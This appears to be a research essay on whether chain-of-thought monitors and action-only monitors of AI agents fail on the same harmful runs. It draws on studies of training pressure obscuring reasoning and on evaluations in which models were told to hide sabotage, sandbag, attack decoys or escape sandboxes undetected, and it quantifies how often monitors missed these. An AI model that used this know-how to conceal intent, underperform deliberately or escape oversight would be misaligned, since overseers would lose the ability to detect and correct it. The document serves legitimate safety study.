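Baker and colleagues' experiment suggests penalising bad outputs but never letting whatever assigns the penalty see the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) showed that this precaution isn't enough, and identified two ways the pressure can still spread to the reasoning.

Training a model to write safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safer, in two ways. First, the same model writes both, usually with many of the same parameters, so what it learns about outputs may generalise to its reasoning. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking outputs, rewarding those outputs reinforces that reasoning too.

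To illustrate the second process, suppose an agent's reasoning is candid in half its runs and bland in the other half. A grader that sees only the outputs rewards 40% of the candid runs and 70% of the bland ones. Bland reasoning then makes up 64% of the rewarded runs. If the agent comes to reason in those proportions, 75% of the next round's rewarded runs will have bland reasoning.

This second process works only if bland reasoning and acceptable outputs are already correlated, because otherwise rewarding outputs would favour neither kind of reasoning. Generalisation doesn't require that correlation, so it could affect even two monitors whose misses were initially unrelated. In both cases, training against the action-only monitor reduces the value of the CoT-only monitor, even though the developers have kept the two separate.

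In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, the same researchers report that two remedies improved monitorability in two of three settings, with task performance comparable to ordinary training or better. They acknowledge that part of the evidence is artificial, since the "bad behaviour" in one setting was factoring a derivative, which the training itself rewarded. Later work by Hadida and colleagues, cited in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (discussed below), found that the loss of candour could carry over to tasks the model wasn't trained on.

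Training can also shape a model's reasoning through human judgement. Korbak and colleagues point out that if people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, the reasoning may influence their ratings. A system trained to imitate those ratings could then pass on the raters' preference for certain reasoning, even without having access to the CoT. Showing users the reasoning could have a similar effect, because a company would be under pressure to make it look respectable.

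Rewarding outputs doesn't always make reasoning harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve monitorability as a side effect, though not reliably. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that the amount of reinforcement learning then in use had not materially reduced monitorability. Output rewards may be more likely to reduce monitorability when they come from a safety grader, because looking innocent can then raise the reward, whereas it doesn't help a model solve a mathematics problem.

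### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that intend to keep reasoning out of the reward have sometimes failed to do so. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic accidentally graded the chain of thought in training runs for Claude Mythos, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The review is mainly about a similar failure at OpenAI, where models that scored transcripts during reinforcement learning could see the reasoning of the models being trained.

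Researchers disagree about how much harm this did. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis. The effect could plausibly be small, because a grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise anything in it. If the grader's instructions concern only the quality of the answer, an admission of cheating may hardly change the score. But the effect depends on what the graders looked for, how often they saw the reasoning, and whether the tasks gave models an opportunity to cheat, so OpenAI's result may not apply to Anthropic's models.

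*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which reports on a small training run that put pressure on the CoT and was not part of any production model. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the pressure caused the change.

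If cheating itself rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46, so the monitor would have done worse mostly because of the extra unmentioned cheats. Google could apparently still recognise these from the solutions, so the pressure had made the reasoning less useful as evidence but left the solutions usable. This was a single small run, and it doesn't show what happened to Claude or to OpenAI's models.

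The selection effect also makes a reassuring finding of "no clear reduction" in candour hard to interpret. If researchers identify misbehaviour partly with a monitor that reads the reasoning, they will miss some of the cases in which training has made the reasoning less candid. The finding is much stronger evidence when they identify misbehaviour in another way, such as with hidden tests.

### Changes that need no pressure on the reasoning

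A model's written reasoning may come to reveal less even if the company never lets a grader influence it. OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle examined how four parts of development affect two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning (no-CoT capability) and how well it can shape that reasoning when instructed to (CoT controllability).

| Part of development | What OpenAI found |
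|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | Better prediction goes with greater no-CoT capability |
| Architecture | Some changes increase no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase CoT controllability |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase CoT controllability |

OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale them up.

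The effect of pretraining may be the hardest to avoid. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step. Developers can't simply stop reducing perplexity, because that is the purpose of pretraining. In the December 2026 post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and called on all the leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to this ability in their own models.

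As an agent gets better at acting without written reasoning, a CoT-only monitor can add less protection even if its misses stay independent of an action-only monitor's. Suppose the CoT-only monitor catches 90% of harmful runs that need written reasoning and 30% of those that don't, while the action-only monitor misses 20% of both kinds, and their misses are independent within each kind. If the share of harmful runs that need written reasoning falls from 80% to 40%, the CoT-only monitor's recall falls from 78% to 54%. The two monitors' misses are still independent overall, but the share of harmful runs that both miss rises from 4.4% to 9.2%.

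Controllability is a more direct threat to independence, because an agent could use it selectively, only in runs where its actions also look innocent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The finding about size and the comparison between models used two families of open-weight models. By November, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of post-training, but developers can no longer assume that more post-training will make reasoning harder for a model to control.

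It is also hard to tell which part of development made a finished model less monitorable. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports, and disputes, OpenAI's claim that neither direct pressure on the CoT nor architecture explained the drop OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra. Comparing finished models can't settle the disagreement because many things change between one model and the next, but a developer could settle it by changing one part of the training at a time.

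### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If training can make reasoning less useful to a monitor, it may also be able to make it more useful. The simplest method is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but in earlier work this gave limited and inconsistent gains. It also requires developers to know in advance what the monitor should look for. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead reward reasoning that helps to predict the output that follows it. Their method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

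For each prompt, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output. The training then asks how much more likely an output is after its own reasoning than after the pieces of reasoning sampled for that prompt, on average:

reward = [log p(output | own reasoning) − log mean p(output | each sampled reasoning)] / length of output.

Suppose the shop's agent makes eight attempts at the repair. In one of them, it writes in its reasoning that it will return the expected price for the one failing order, and then does so. If that edit has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 10% after the reasoning from each of the other seven attempts, its average probability is 18.75%. The edit is 4.3 times as likely after its own reasoning as on average, so the reward is positive. If the reasoning were so vague that the edit was equally likely after all eight attempts' reasoning, the reward would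 be zero.

The training also caps the reward for reasoning that is already informative, so that it concentrates on less informative cases. It penalises the model when the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs. Without that penalty, the model could earn reward by inventing a private code in which harmless-looking phrases stood for particular outputs.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor for different reasons.

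| What had damaged the reasoning | Before the new training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for short reasoning | Score for legibility and coverage had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on science questions | Regained 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length |
| Pressure from a CoT-only monitor during coding tasks | 86% of programs cheated, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats | 27% cheated, and the monitor caught 37% |
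| Synthetic documents about concealing product defects and about CoT monitoring | A customer-support model denied known defects in 56% of replies, and the monitor caught 40% of the denials | It denied them in 25%, and the monitor caught 93% |

In the first case, the training recovered 42% of the loss on a broad set of academic questions and 24% on competition mathematics, less than the "most or all" in the paper's abstract. In the other two cases, the better measure is how often misbehaviour went undetected. Undetected cheats fell from 85% of all programs to 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of replies about defective products to under 2%. False alarms remained rare, at 3.9% for the coding model and under 1% for the customer-support model.

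Without the penalty for changing the meaning of the reasoning, the monitor caught 55% of the remaining cheats in the coding test, but it also flagged 20% of programs that didn't cheat. Only 21% of programs solved the task honestly, compared with 49% with the penalty.

The improvements came partly from a change in behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish **revelation**, in which a model keeps its strategy but writes it down, from **replacement**, in which it switches to a different strategy. To see which had occurred in the coding test, they gave the original, cheating model the reasoning that the retrained model had written. It solved 48% of the tasks honestly, compared with 12% when it used its own reasoning. The original model could therefore already write correct programs when given suitable reasoning, and retraining had mostly taught it to produce that reasoning itself. The remaining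 cheats had become easier to detect, which suggests some revelation as well.

The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, CoT monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether a small open model's response would be unsafe, measured by balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight. In the experiment on short reasoning, the training left the model's ability to control its CoT roughly unchanged after the researchers adjusted for length. Anwar and colleagues caution that all of these results come from controlled experiments. It is still unknown whether the gains would survive later training or pressure to evade a monitor, or extend to naturally occurring failures in stronger agents.

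### Does more informative reasoning add anything to the actions?

For an overseer who already has an action-only monitor, better CoT-only recall isn't enough. The reasoning has to help where the actions don't. With A for the actions, C for the reasoning and H for whether the run is harmful, the chain rule for information gives

I(A, H; C) = I(A; C) + I(H; C | A).

The new training raises the first term on the right, which measures how well reasoning and actions predict each other. The reward does not include the second term, which measures what the reasoning adds for someone who has read the actions. Reasoning that copied the action word for word in advance would maximize the first term and contribute nothing to the second.

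None of the three test cases shows whether the second term rose. The monitors in the coding and customer-support tests read only the reasoning, and the researchers did not compare them with an action-only monitor. In both tests, the prompt and output are also enough to determine whether the model misbehaved. The model cheated if its program passes the tests it could see and fails the hidden ones, and it deceived the customer if it denied a defect that the internal report in the prompt confirms. A perfect reader of the prompt and output would therefore learn nothing more from the reasoning, before or after the training.

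Most likely, then, this training mainly makes reasoning and actions agree. This is an inference, but it fits what Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in their summary, that consistency between reasoning and output increased across their settings. Agreement still helps monitors that have to act before the agent does, or that struggle to follow long programs.

It could also make the two monitors less independent. Suppose that out of 100 harmful runs, an action-only monitor catches 80 and a CoT-only monitor catches 50, and their misses are independent, so 10 runs escape both. Training then raises the CoT-only monitor's catch to 80. If the action-only monitor was already catching all 30 of the newly detected runs, 10 runs still escape both, whereas independent misses would leave 4. The sincere but mistaken rounding rule in the shop might be one of the remaining runs, since the agent's reasoning there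 predicts its edit almost perfectly and both monitors accept the run.

The training could instead help most with runs whose actions are ambiguous, if it leads agents to write down choices that someone reading only the actions would overlook. Researchers could test this by running both monitors on the same labelled runs and counting how many of the action-only monitor's misses the CoT-only monitor catches before and after training. They would need to include harms that a monitor can't confirm or rule out from the output alone, such as sandbagging.

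## Can a single ability to conceal defeat both monitors?

Training can make an agent's reasoning less revealing even if the agent knows nothing about monitors. An agent that understands what the monitors look for could go further, leaving its intent out of its reasoning and choosing actions that pass for ordinary work. It would do both in exactly the runs where it had something to hide, so both monitors would miss the same runs. In the nuclear engineers' terms, the root cause is the agent's knowledge and skill, and the coupling mechanism is that one agent produces both the reasoning and the actions.

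Jordan Taylor, who co-wrote AISI's December report on monitorability, holds a similar view in a personal capacity. Taylor thinks oversight is fairly good at present, because it usually catches AI systems that deliberately do bad things. But Taylor sees the main problem as models becoming more capable in general, including at subversion and at understanding their own situation. Using two monitors that read different text, or that run on different language models, wouldn't remove that problem.

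### Five things an agent would need

General capability is too broad a cause to test. To hide harm from both monitors, an agent needs at least five narrower abilities, most of which directly help it evade only one monitor.

| What the agent needs | Threat to the CoT-only monitor | Threat to the action-only monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| CoT controllability | Yes | No |
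| No-CoT capability | Yes | No |
| Skill at inconspicuous action | No | Yes |
| Willingness to conceal | Yes | Yes |

Awareness and willingness, which threaten both monitors, determine when an agent tries to hide something, but whether it succeeds depends on the three skills. OpenAI found that the increases in GPT-6 Astra's CoT controllability and no-CoT capability were correlated. The skills can also support each other. For example, an agent that can plan without writing might work out an inconspicuous action and leave no trace of the planning.

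A small model shows how these components combine. Let w be the share of harmful runs in which the agent tries to conceal the harm. In those runs the CoT-only monitor misses a share r and the action-only monitor a share s. In the other harmful runs they miss c₀ and a₀. If their misses are independent within each group, the covariance from the earlier derivation is

cov = w × (1 − w) × (r − c₀) × (s − a₀).

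The covariance is zero if concealment works on only one monitor. It is also zero if the agent always conceals, because then all harmful runs are equally hard to detect. Suppose the monitors miss 10% and 20% of harmful runs without concealment, and successful concealment raises a monitor's miss rate to 90%.

| The agent | CoT-only misses | Action-only misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
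|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never conceals | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Conceals in a fifth of harmful runs, in its reasoning only | 26% | 20% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Conceals in a fifth of harmful runs, in both texts | 26% | 34% | 17.8% | 8.8% |
| Always conceals, in both texts | 90% | 90% | 81% | 81% |

An agent that hides things only in its reasoning weakens one monitor and leaves the other as good a backup as before. An agent that can hide things from both monitors almost every time is more dangerous, yet the monitors' misses can be uncorrelated. A lack of correlation is therefore reassuring only if the joint miss rate, the share of cases that both monitors miss, is also low.

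The common-cause argument depends on three claims. There is now a good deal of evidence that models can hide intent in their reasoning, some evidence that they can hide it in their actions, and very little evidence that they do both in the same runs.

### How much models can keep out of their reasoning

OpenAI measures controllability by giving a model an exam question and a rule for its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. Longer chains of thought make the rule harder to follow, so a fair comparison uses chains of similar length. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase held across three sets of questions and eight kinds of rule.

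AISI tested Astra before its release in September and found a similar change. In the results OpenAI published, Astra followed AISI's rule in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Control again weakened as the reasoning grew longer. AISI also found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models. People could generally follow it, but it contained more unclear phrases.

The same tests measured no-CoT capability by how long a person would need to solve the mathematics problems that a model can solve half the time without writing anything. AISI put the limit at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a broader set of 43 benchmarks. It gives a limit of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and finds that the limit has doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, the step from Sol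 to Astra would have taken about three years. AISI warned that its estimate for Astra might be too high if the model's training data included similar problems.

In AISI's December report, Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, says that Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested before it had got beyond about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

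This evidence bears on r, the share of concealed runs that a CoT-only monitor would miss, but doesn't measure it. A model that can write its reasoning in lowercase on request has some of the control it would need to censor that reasoning. It may still be unable to censor the right things while planning a harmful act. Neither skill shows whether the model could also hide its actions. OpenAI points out that overseeing a model that writes no reasoning amounts to action-only monitoring. This removes one layer of defence, but it doesn't mean that the action monitor fails too.

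### What monitors caught when Astra had something to hide

OpenAI also ran tests in which Astra carried out a forbidden task. The researchers told it to do so, then removed that instruction from the record before any monitor read it.

| Forbidden task | What OpenAI told Astra about monitoring | CoT-only monitor | Full-context monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a decoy system | Nothing | Caught every attack | Caught every attack |
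| Attacking a decoy system | That a CoT-only monitor was reading | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every attack |
| Attacking a decoy system | To evade that monitor | Caught fewer still | Caught every attack |
| Sabotaging a copy of OpenAI's services | To hide the sabotage | Missed it much more often than with Sol | Missed almost none |
| Escaping from a test sandbox | To hide the escape | Missed some escapes, mainly at low reasoning settings | Missed none |

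Astra's behaviour in the decoy test changed when it merely learned that a CoT-only monitor was reading. It wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks came with none at all, even at the highest reasoning settings. OpenAI had not asked it to evade anything, so this result shows some inclination to conceal as well as the ability. (Astra rarely attacked the decoy of its own accord, which is why the researchers had to tell it to.)

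The full-context monitor caught every attack, even in runs without any reasoning, where it was in effect an action-only monitor. This is evidence that reading actions is valuable. At least here, the agent could withhold its reasoning without weakening the evidence from its actions.

But this was an easy test for the action monitor. OpenAI describes the actions as highly incriminating, so s was zero and the covariance had to be zero too. The researchers had also told Astra that the monitor could not see its tool calls. If Astra believed this, it had no reason to disguise its actions, even if it could do so well. To test the common-cause argument, the researchers would have had to tell Astra that someone was reading both its chain of thought and its tool calls.

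In the sabotage test, Astra did have a reason to hide its actions, because it was told to hide the sabotage from monitors in general. Monitors that could see actions still did far better than the CoT-only monitor. The monitor that missed almost nothing read the full transcript, but the researchers had built it for high recall with little concern for false alarms. A monitor tuned to flag 5% of harmless runs might miss more. OpenAI's production system ranks alerts by urgency, and only the top rank pages the security team. It sometimes ranked Astra's sabotage lower, so a harmful run can produce an alert without getting a fast response.

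### Reasoning that is too long to hide

The most encouraging result for CoT monitoring comes from an OpenAI test in which models tried to solve a mathematics problem secretly while working on a programming task. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Neither Astra nor Sol solved one undetected. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve openly. Astra solved them, but a full-context monitor always noticed that it was working on something else.

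OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers from this and similar findings that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, but the mathematics test made the monitor's task easier in two ways. The monitor was set to look for an irrelevant mathematics task, whereas in ordinary use it would have to recognise any of a wide range of harms. And a mathematics problem is unrelated to the program the agent is meant to write, so every line about it stands out.

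Harmful reasoning does not have to stand out in that way. On Bürger and colleagues' scale, the mathematics test belongs at Level 3.m, where the reasoning to be hidden takes many consecutive steps, but the shop's false repair may be only at Level 1. The agent might reason for thousands of tokens about the pricing code before adding its special case, and nearly all of that reasoning would be the same as an honest programmer's.

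### Sandbagging, where there was only one source of evidence

Sandbagging produced the worst results, which also come closest to measuring how often both monitors miss the same case. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on two tests, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities and a set of programming tasks. One monitor read only the reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging. The other was the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which read the full transcript.

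When Astra was told to evade detection, the CoT-only monitor flagged fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra sandbagged, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. On the programming tasks, that monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. The production monitor caught almost none on the questions and 2.1% on the programming tasks. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

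If both monitors judged the same runs, they both missed 97.9% of cases on the programming tasks, because the CoT-only monitor missed everything and the production monitor missed 97.9%. On the questions, the joint miss rate must have been about 89% or higher. These rates are very high, but they aren't evidence of correlated errors. On the programming tasks, independent errors would give the same joint rate, 100% × 97.9%.

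They also don't show that Astra defeated two working monitors with one skill. On the multiple-choice questions, the production monitor also caught almost none of Sol's sandbagging, although a monitor looking for sandbagging detected it from Sol's reasoning nearly every time. Concealment can't explain that failure, because the evidence was in the transcript. More likely, a general monitor for misbehaviour doesn't treat a wrong answer as something to investigate. Concealment does seem to have mattered on the programming tasks, where the production monitor's recall was already below 50% and fell to 2.1% after OpenAI told Astra to evade detection.

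Actions barely reveal sandbagging, so a₀ is close to 100% and concealment can't raise it much. An agent that can control its reasoning therefore doesn't need to be good at acting inconspicuously, and an overseer with both monitors has to rely on the chain-of-thought monitor to catch sandbagging.

Astra's results therefore lie at two extremes: the actions revealed everything in the decoy test and almost nothing in the sandbagging tests. In both cases the formula gives a covariance at or near zero, regardless of what the agent can do with its reasoning. A common cause would show up between these extremes, where an agent can make its actions more or less conspicuous.

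### Actions that raise no alarm

AISI's December report includes a test of this middle kind. Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach) while an action-only monitor watched. According to 凤凰网, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the most weakly protected sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI has not disclosed. The Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

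AISI's 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to make an attempt. Over all runs, about 16% ended in an undetected escape (45% of the remaining 36%). If an earlier model had never refused, its rate over all runs could have been nearly as high.

The figure also counts only attempts that both succeed and go undetected, so it isn't a miss rate. Suppose an earlier model escapes in 30% of attempts and the monitor misses half of those escapes, which gives 15%. A newer model that escapes in 90% of attempts would score 45% against the same monitor with the same miss rate. Some of the rise could therefore come from getting better at escaping, not at looking ordinary. Separating the two would require knowing how many attempts succeeded.

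The main limitation for the common-cause argument is that the monitor did not read the models' reasoning. The result raises the estimate of s for recent models, but a CoT-only monitor might have caught all or none of the escapes that the action-only monitor missed.

It also concerns a different model from most of the evidence about reasoning. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can keep things out of its reasoning, and AISI's sandbox test shows that Mythos 5.2 can act without setting off an alarm. A common cause for both monitors failing requires one model with both skills. Such models probably exist, since Anthropic has ranked Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models both at controlling its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. But a model with both skills may not use them in the same runs.

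### Simple harms may be the shared weak spot

The action-only monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and Astra couldn't hide long mathematical reasoning. Both findings seem encouraging. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

Together, however, these two findings point towards dependence. If a complex harm exposes an agent through both its reasoning and its actions, both monitors do well on the complex cases and their misses are concentrated in the simple ones, so the misses have positive covariance. In the invented example below, half the harmful runs are simple and half are complex, and the two monitors' misses are independent within each half.

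| | CoT-only misses | Action-only misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple half | 60% | 45% | 27% |
| Complex half | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| All harmful runs | 32.5% | 25% | 13.6% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 8.1%, but the true joint rate is about two thirds higher. The misses coincide without any coordination by the agent in this example, because simple tasks leave less evidence for both monitors.

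It is uncertain how far this applies to real agents, because the two findings come from different tests with different models, and in the mathematics test the monitor read both texts. Simple harms can also be very obvious. Some of Astra's attacks on the decoy needed no written reasoning, yet every one was still detectable from the actions. Both monitors would be weak against harms that are simple and easy to mistake for normal work.

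### Two signals that weakened on different tasks

A looped language model goes through its stack of layers several times, rather than once, before choosing each token, so it can do more processing per token. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) increased the number of loops from four to eight in two small models from the Ouro family. They kept everything else the same, which allows a closer look at whether the two kinds of evidence decline together.

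Each task was a question with an addition that helped the model answer, such as a user's correct guess or an extra piece of evidence. A monitor then judged whether the model had relied on the addition. The scores below are for the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, when it was told not to reveal what had influenced it. A score of 100% means the monitor reported the influence at least as often as the researchers' minimum estimate of how often it made a difference.

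| Task | CoT-only score, four to eight loops | Action-only score, four to eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 78% to 42% | 3% to 4% |
| Science | 41% to 24% | 5% to 1% |
| Engineering | 54% to 44% | 14% to 11% |
| Legal judgement | 93% to 95% | 41% to 7% |
| Personal preference | 99% to 99% | 19% to 2% |

On the whole, extra loops did not weaken both signals on the same tasks. The reasoning became less revealing on the first three tasks, where the actions (here, just the final answers) had revealed little to begin with. On the last two, the actions became much less revealing, but the reasoning still revealed almost everything. Both scores fell on science and engineering, though the action-only monitor's score had very little room to fall there.

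Concealment doesn't explain the fall in the action-only scores either. Without any instruction to hide things, the action-only score for legal judgement fell even further, from 93% to 32%, while the CoT-only score stayed above 99%. Wang and colleagues found in selected examples that final answers had often become shorter and no longer included an explanation. The larger Ouro model, with 2.6 billion parameters, showed no such fall on these two tasks.

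The study's other comparison gives stronger evidence against a single ability to conceal. It covers seven open models with up to 35 billion parameters, only one of them looped. Wang and colleagues told these models to evade a monitor that would look for the influence. The average action-only score fell for all seven models, from between 29% and 64% to between 21% and 38%. The average CoT-only score rose for all seven, from between 66% and 81% to between 79% and 95%. The models removed the evidence from their answers but often discussed the instruction in their reasoning. They could hide something in an answer but not in their reasoning, so for them these were clearly separate skills.

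These models are small and resemble Sol more than Astra. Sol's reasoning revealed its sandbagging nearly every time, even when Sol was told to evade detection, and Astra's rarely did. The comparison may therefore describe a stage that the most capable models are leaving. While a model can control its answers but not its reasoning, its attempts at concealment make the CoT-only monitor more valuable as a complement, but that advantage disappears once the model can control both.

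These scores can't supply a joint miss rate. As in OpenAI's intervention tests, the researchers can't tell which particular answers the addition influenced.

### Correlation across models and across cases

Much of the concern about a common cause comes from the trend that new models are harder to monitor through their reasoning, and some are also harder to monitor through their actions. But a correlation across models doesn't establish that the two monitors tend to miss the same cases. An example with three invented generations of a model illustrates the difference.

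| Generation | CoT-only misses | Action-only misses | Smallest possible joint rate | Joint rate if independent | Largest possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The two miss rates rise in lockstep from one generation to the next, but this trend doesn't show whether the monitors miss the same runs. Within the third generation, they might both miss exactly the same half of harmful runs, or each might catch every run the other misses.

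The joint miss rate can rise even when one monitor improves as the other gets worse. Under ordinary conditions, Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, and its actions revealed more. Suppose that, from one model to the next, the CoT-only monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% and the action-only monitor's falls from 40% to 30%. The joint miss rate was at most 10% for the old model, but it could be 30% for the new one if both monitors miss the same runs.

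Mixing data from several models can create a correlation between the monitors' misses that no single model has. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful runs from the first generation and 50% from the third, and the misses are independent within each generation. If researchers pool equal numbers of runs from the two, each monitor misses 30% overall. Independence in the pooled data would predict that both miss 9% of runs, but the actual rate is 13%. A company that uses only the third model couldn't learn from this correlation how its own monitors overlap, and its joint miss rate would still be 25%.

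The trend across models does matter for planning, because an overseer might accept weaker evidence from reasoning on the assumption that the action-only monitor will make up for it. If both monitors get worse with each generation, that assumption fails when it is needed, even if their misses stay independent, as the rise from 1% to 25% shows. 凤凰网 reports that AISI sees no sign of the trend reversing on its own and expects that overseers may be able to reliably detect fewer kinds of misbehaviour from either text alone.

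### Ability is not inclination

Most of these results come from tests in which researchers told a model to misbehave, to hide it, or both. They show what r and s could be if a model tried to hide its misbehavior. They give little evidence about w, the share of harmful runs in which it would try without being told. The covariance depends on all three.

The few results on inclination to conceal don't agree. Just learning of a monitor made Astra write less when it attacked the decoy. It had no such effect in the multiple-choice sandbagging test, where the monitor's recall stayed about the same until OpenAI explicitly told Astra to evade it. This may be because Astra was told what the monitor could and could not see in the decoy test, but only that someone was monitoring the reasoning in the sandbagging test.

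凤凰网 reports that some agents OpenAI used internally had tried to interfere with records or monitoring, that their reasoning had remained transparent when they did, and that METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning. In those cases the CoT revealed the attempt, but a company is more likely to discover an attempt when the reasoning is candid.

Mythos 5.2 declined most opportunities to escape even with its safeguards off, which also suggests that a model can be able to misbehave without being inclined to. OpenAI likewise reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

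However, as in Baker and colleagues' training experiment, fewer flags could mean either less misbehaviour or weaker monitoring. OpenAI doesn't rely on this count alone. It has since cautioned that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider both the limits of monitoring and models' awareness that they are being tested.

That awareness is now common. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网. This could bias an estimate of w in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also comply more readily with an instruction to hide something because it assumes the exercise is harmless.

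Awareness could also distort measurements of the monitors. On programming tasks, a CoT monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked the model to be less monitorable than when it asked the model to be more monitorable. The same requests made little difference to Sol. Astra didn't become easier to monitor than usual when asked, so there is no sign that it could make a monitor look better than it normally is. But if a model was candid during testing and less so afterwards, the measured miss rates and the estimate of how much the misses overlap would no longer apply.

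Monitors also need to catch problems that involve no concealment. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among the things that overseers need to detect, along with unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. The shop's agent that believed its rounding rule was correct had nothing to hide, and both monitors still passed its repair.

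## Do the monitors themselves make the same mistakes?

Two monitors that read different text can still fail for the same reason. Both may lack a document they need, such as the shop's pricing policy. The same language model may judge both texts, both texts may come from the same log, or a single setting may control whether either monitor runs. Any of these can make both monitors fail to flag a bad run, even if the agent is bad at hiding what it does.

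### How often language models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of different models are. The researchers used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both models got wrong.

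| Leaderboard | Average share of joint errors with the same wrong answer | Share expected from random choice among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two monitors miss the same harmful run, which is what the overseer needs to know. A monitor's only possible mistake on a harmful run is to pass it, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree.

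This evidence is more relevant to how similar a monitor is to the agent. Suppose a monitor checks the agent's work by deciding what it would have done itself. The agent makes 100 mistakes, and the monitor would also go wrong on 40 of those tasks. If it would make the same mistake as the agent on 60% of those 40, the rate on Helm, it approves 24 mistakes. At the chance rate of a third, it would approve about 13. If the agent and both monitors run on similar models, the same mistaken belief can cause the agent to make an error and both monitors to approve it.

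Kim and colleagues found this effect when they had the best model from each company grade the others against its own answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also underestimated stronger models, because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were wrong. In monitoring, that second error would produce false alarms.

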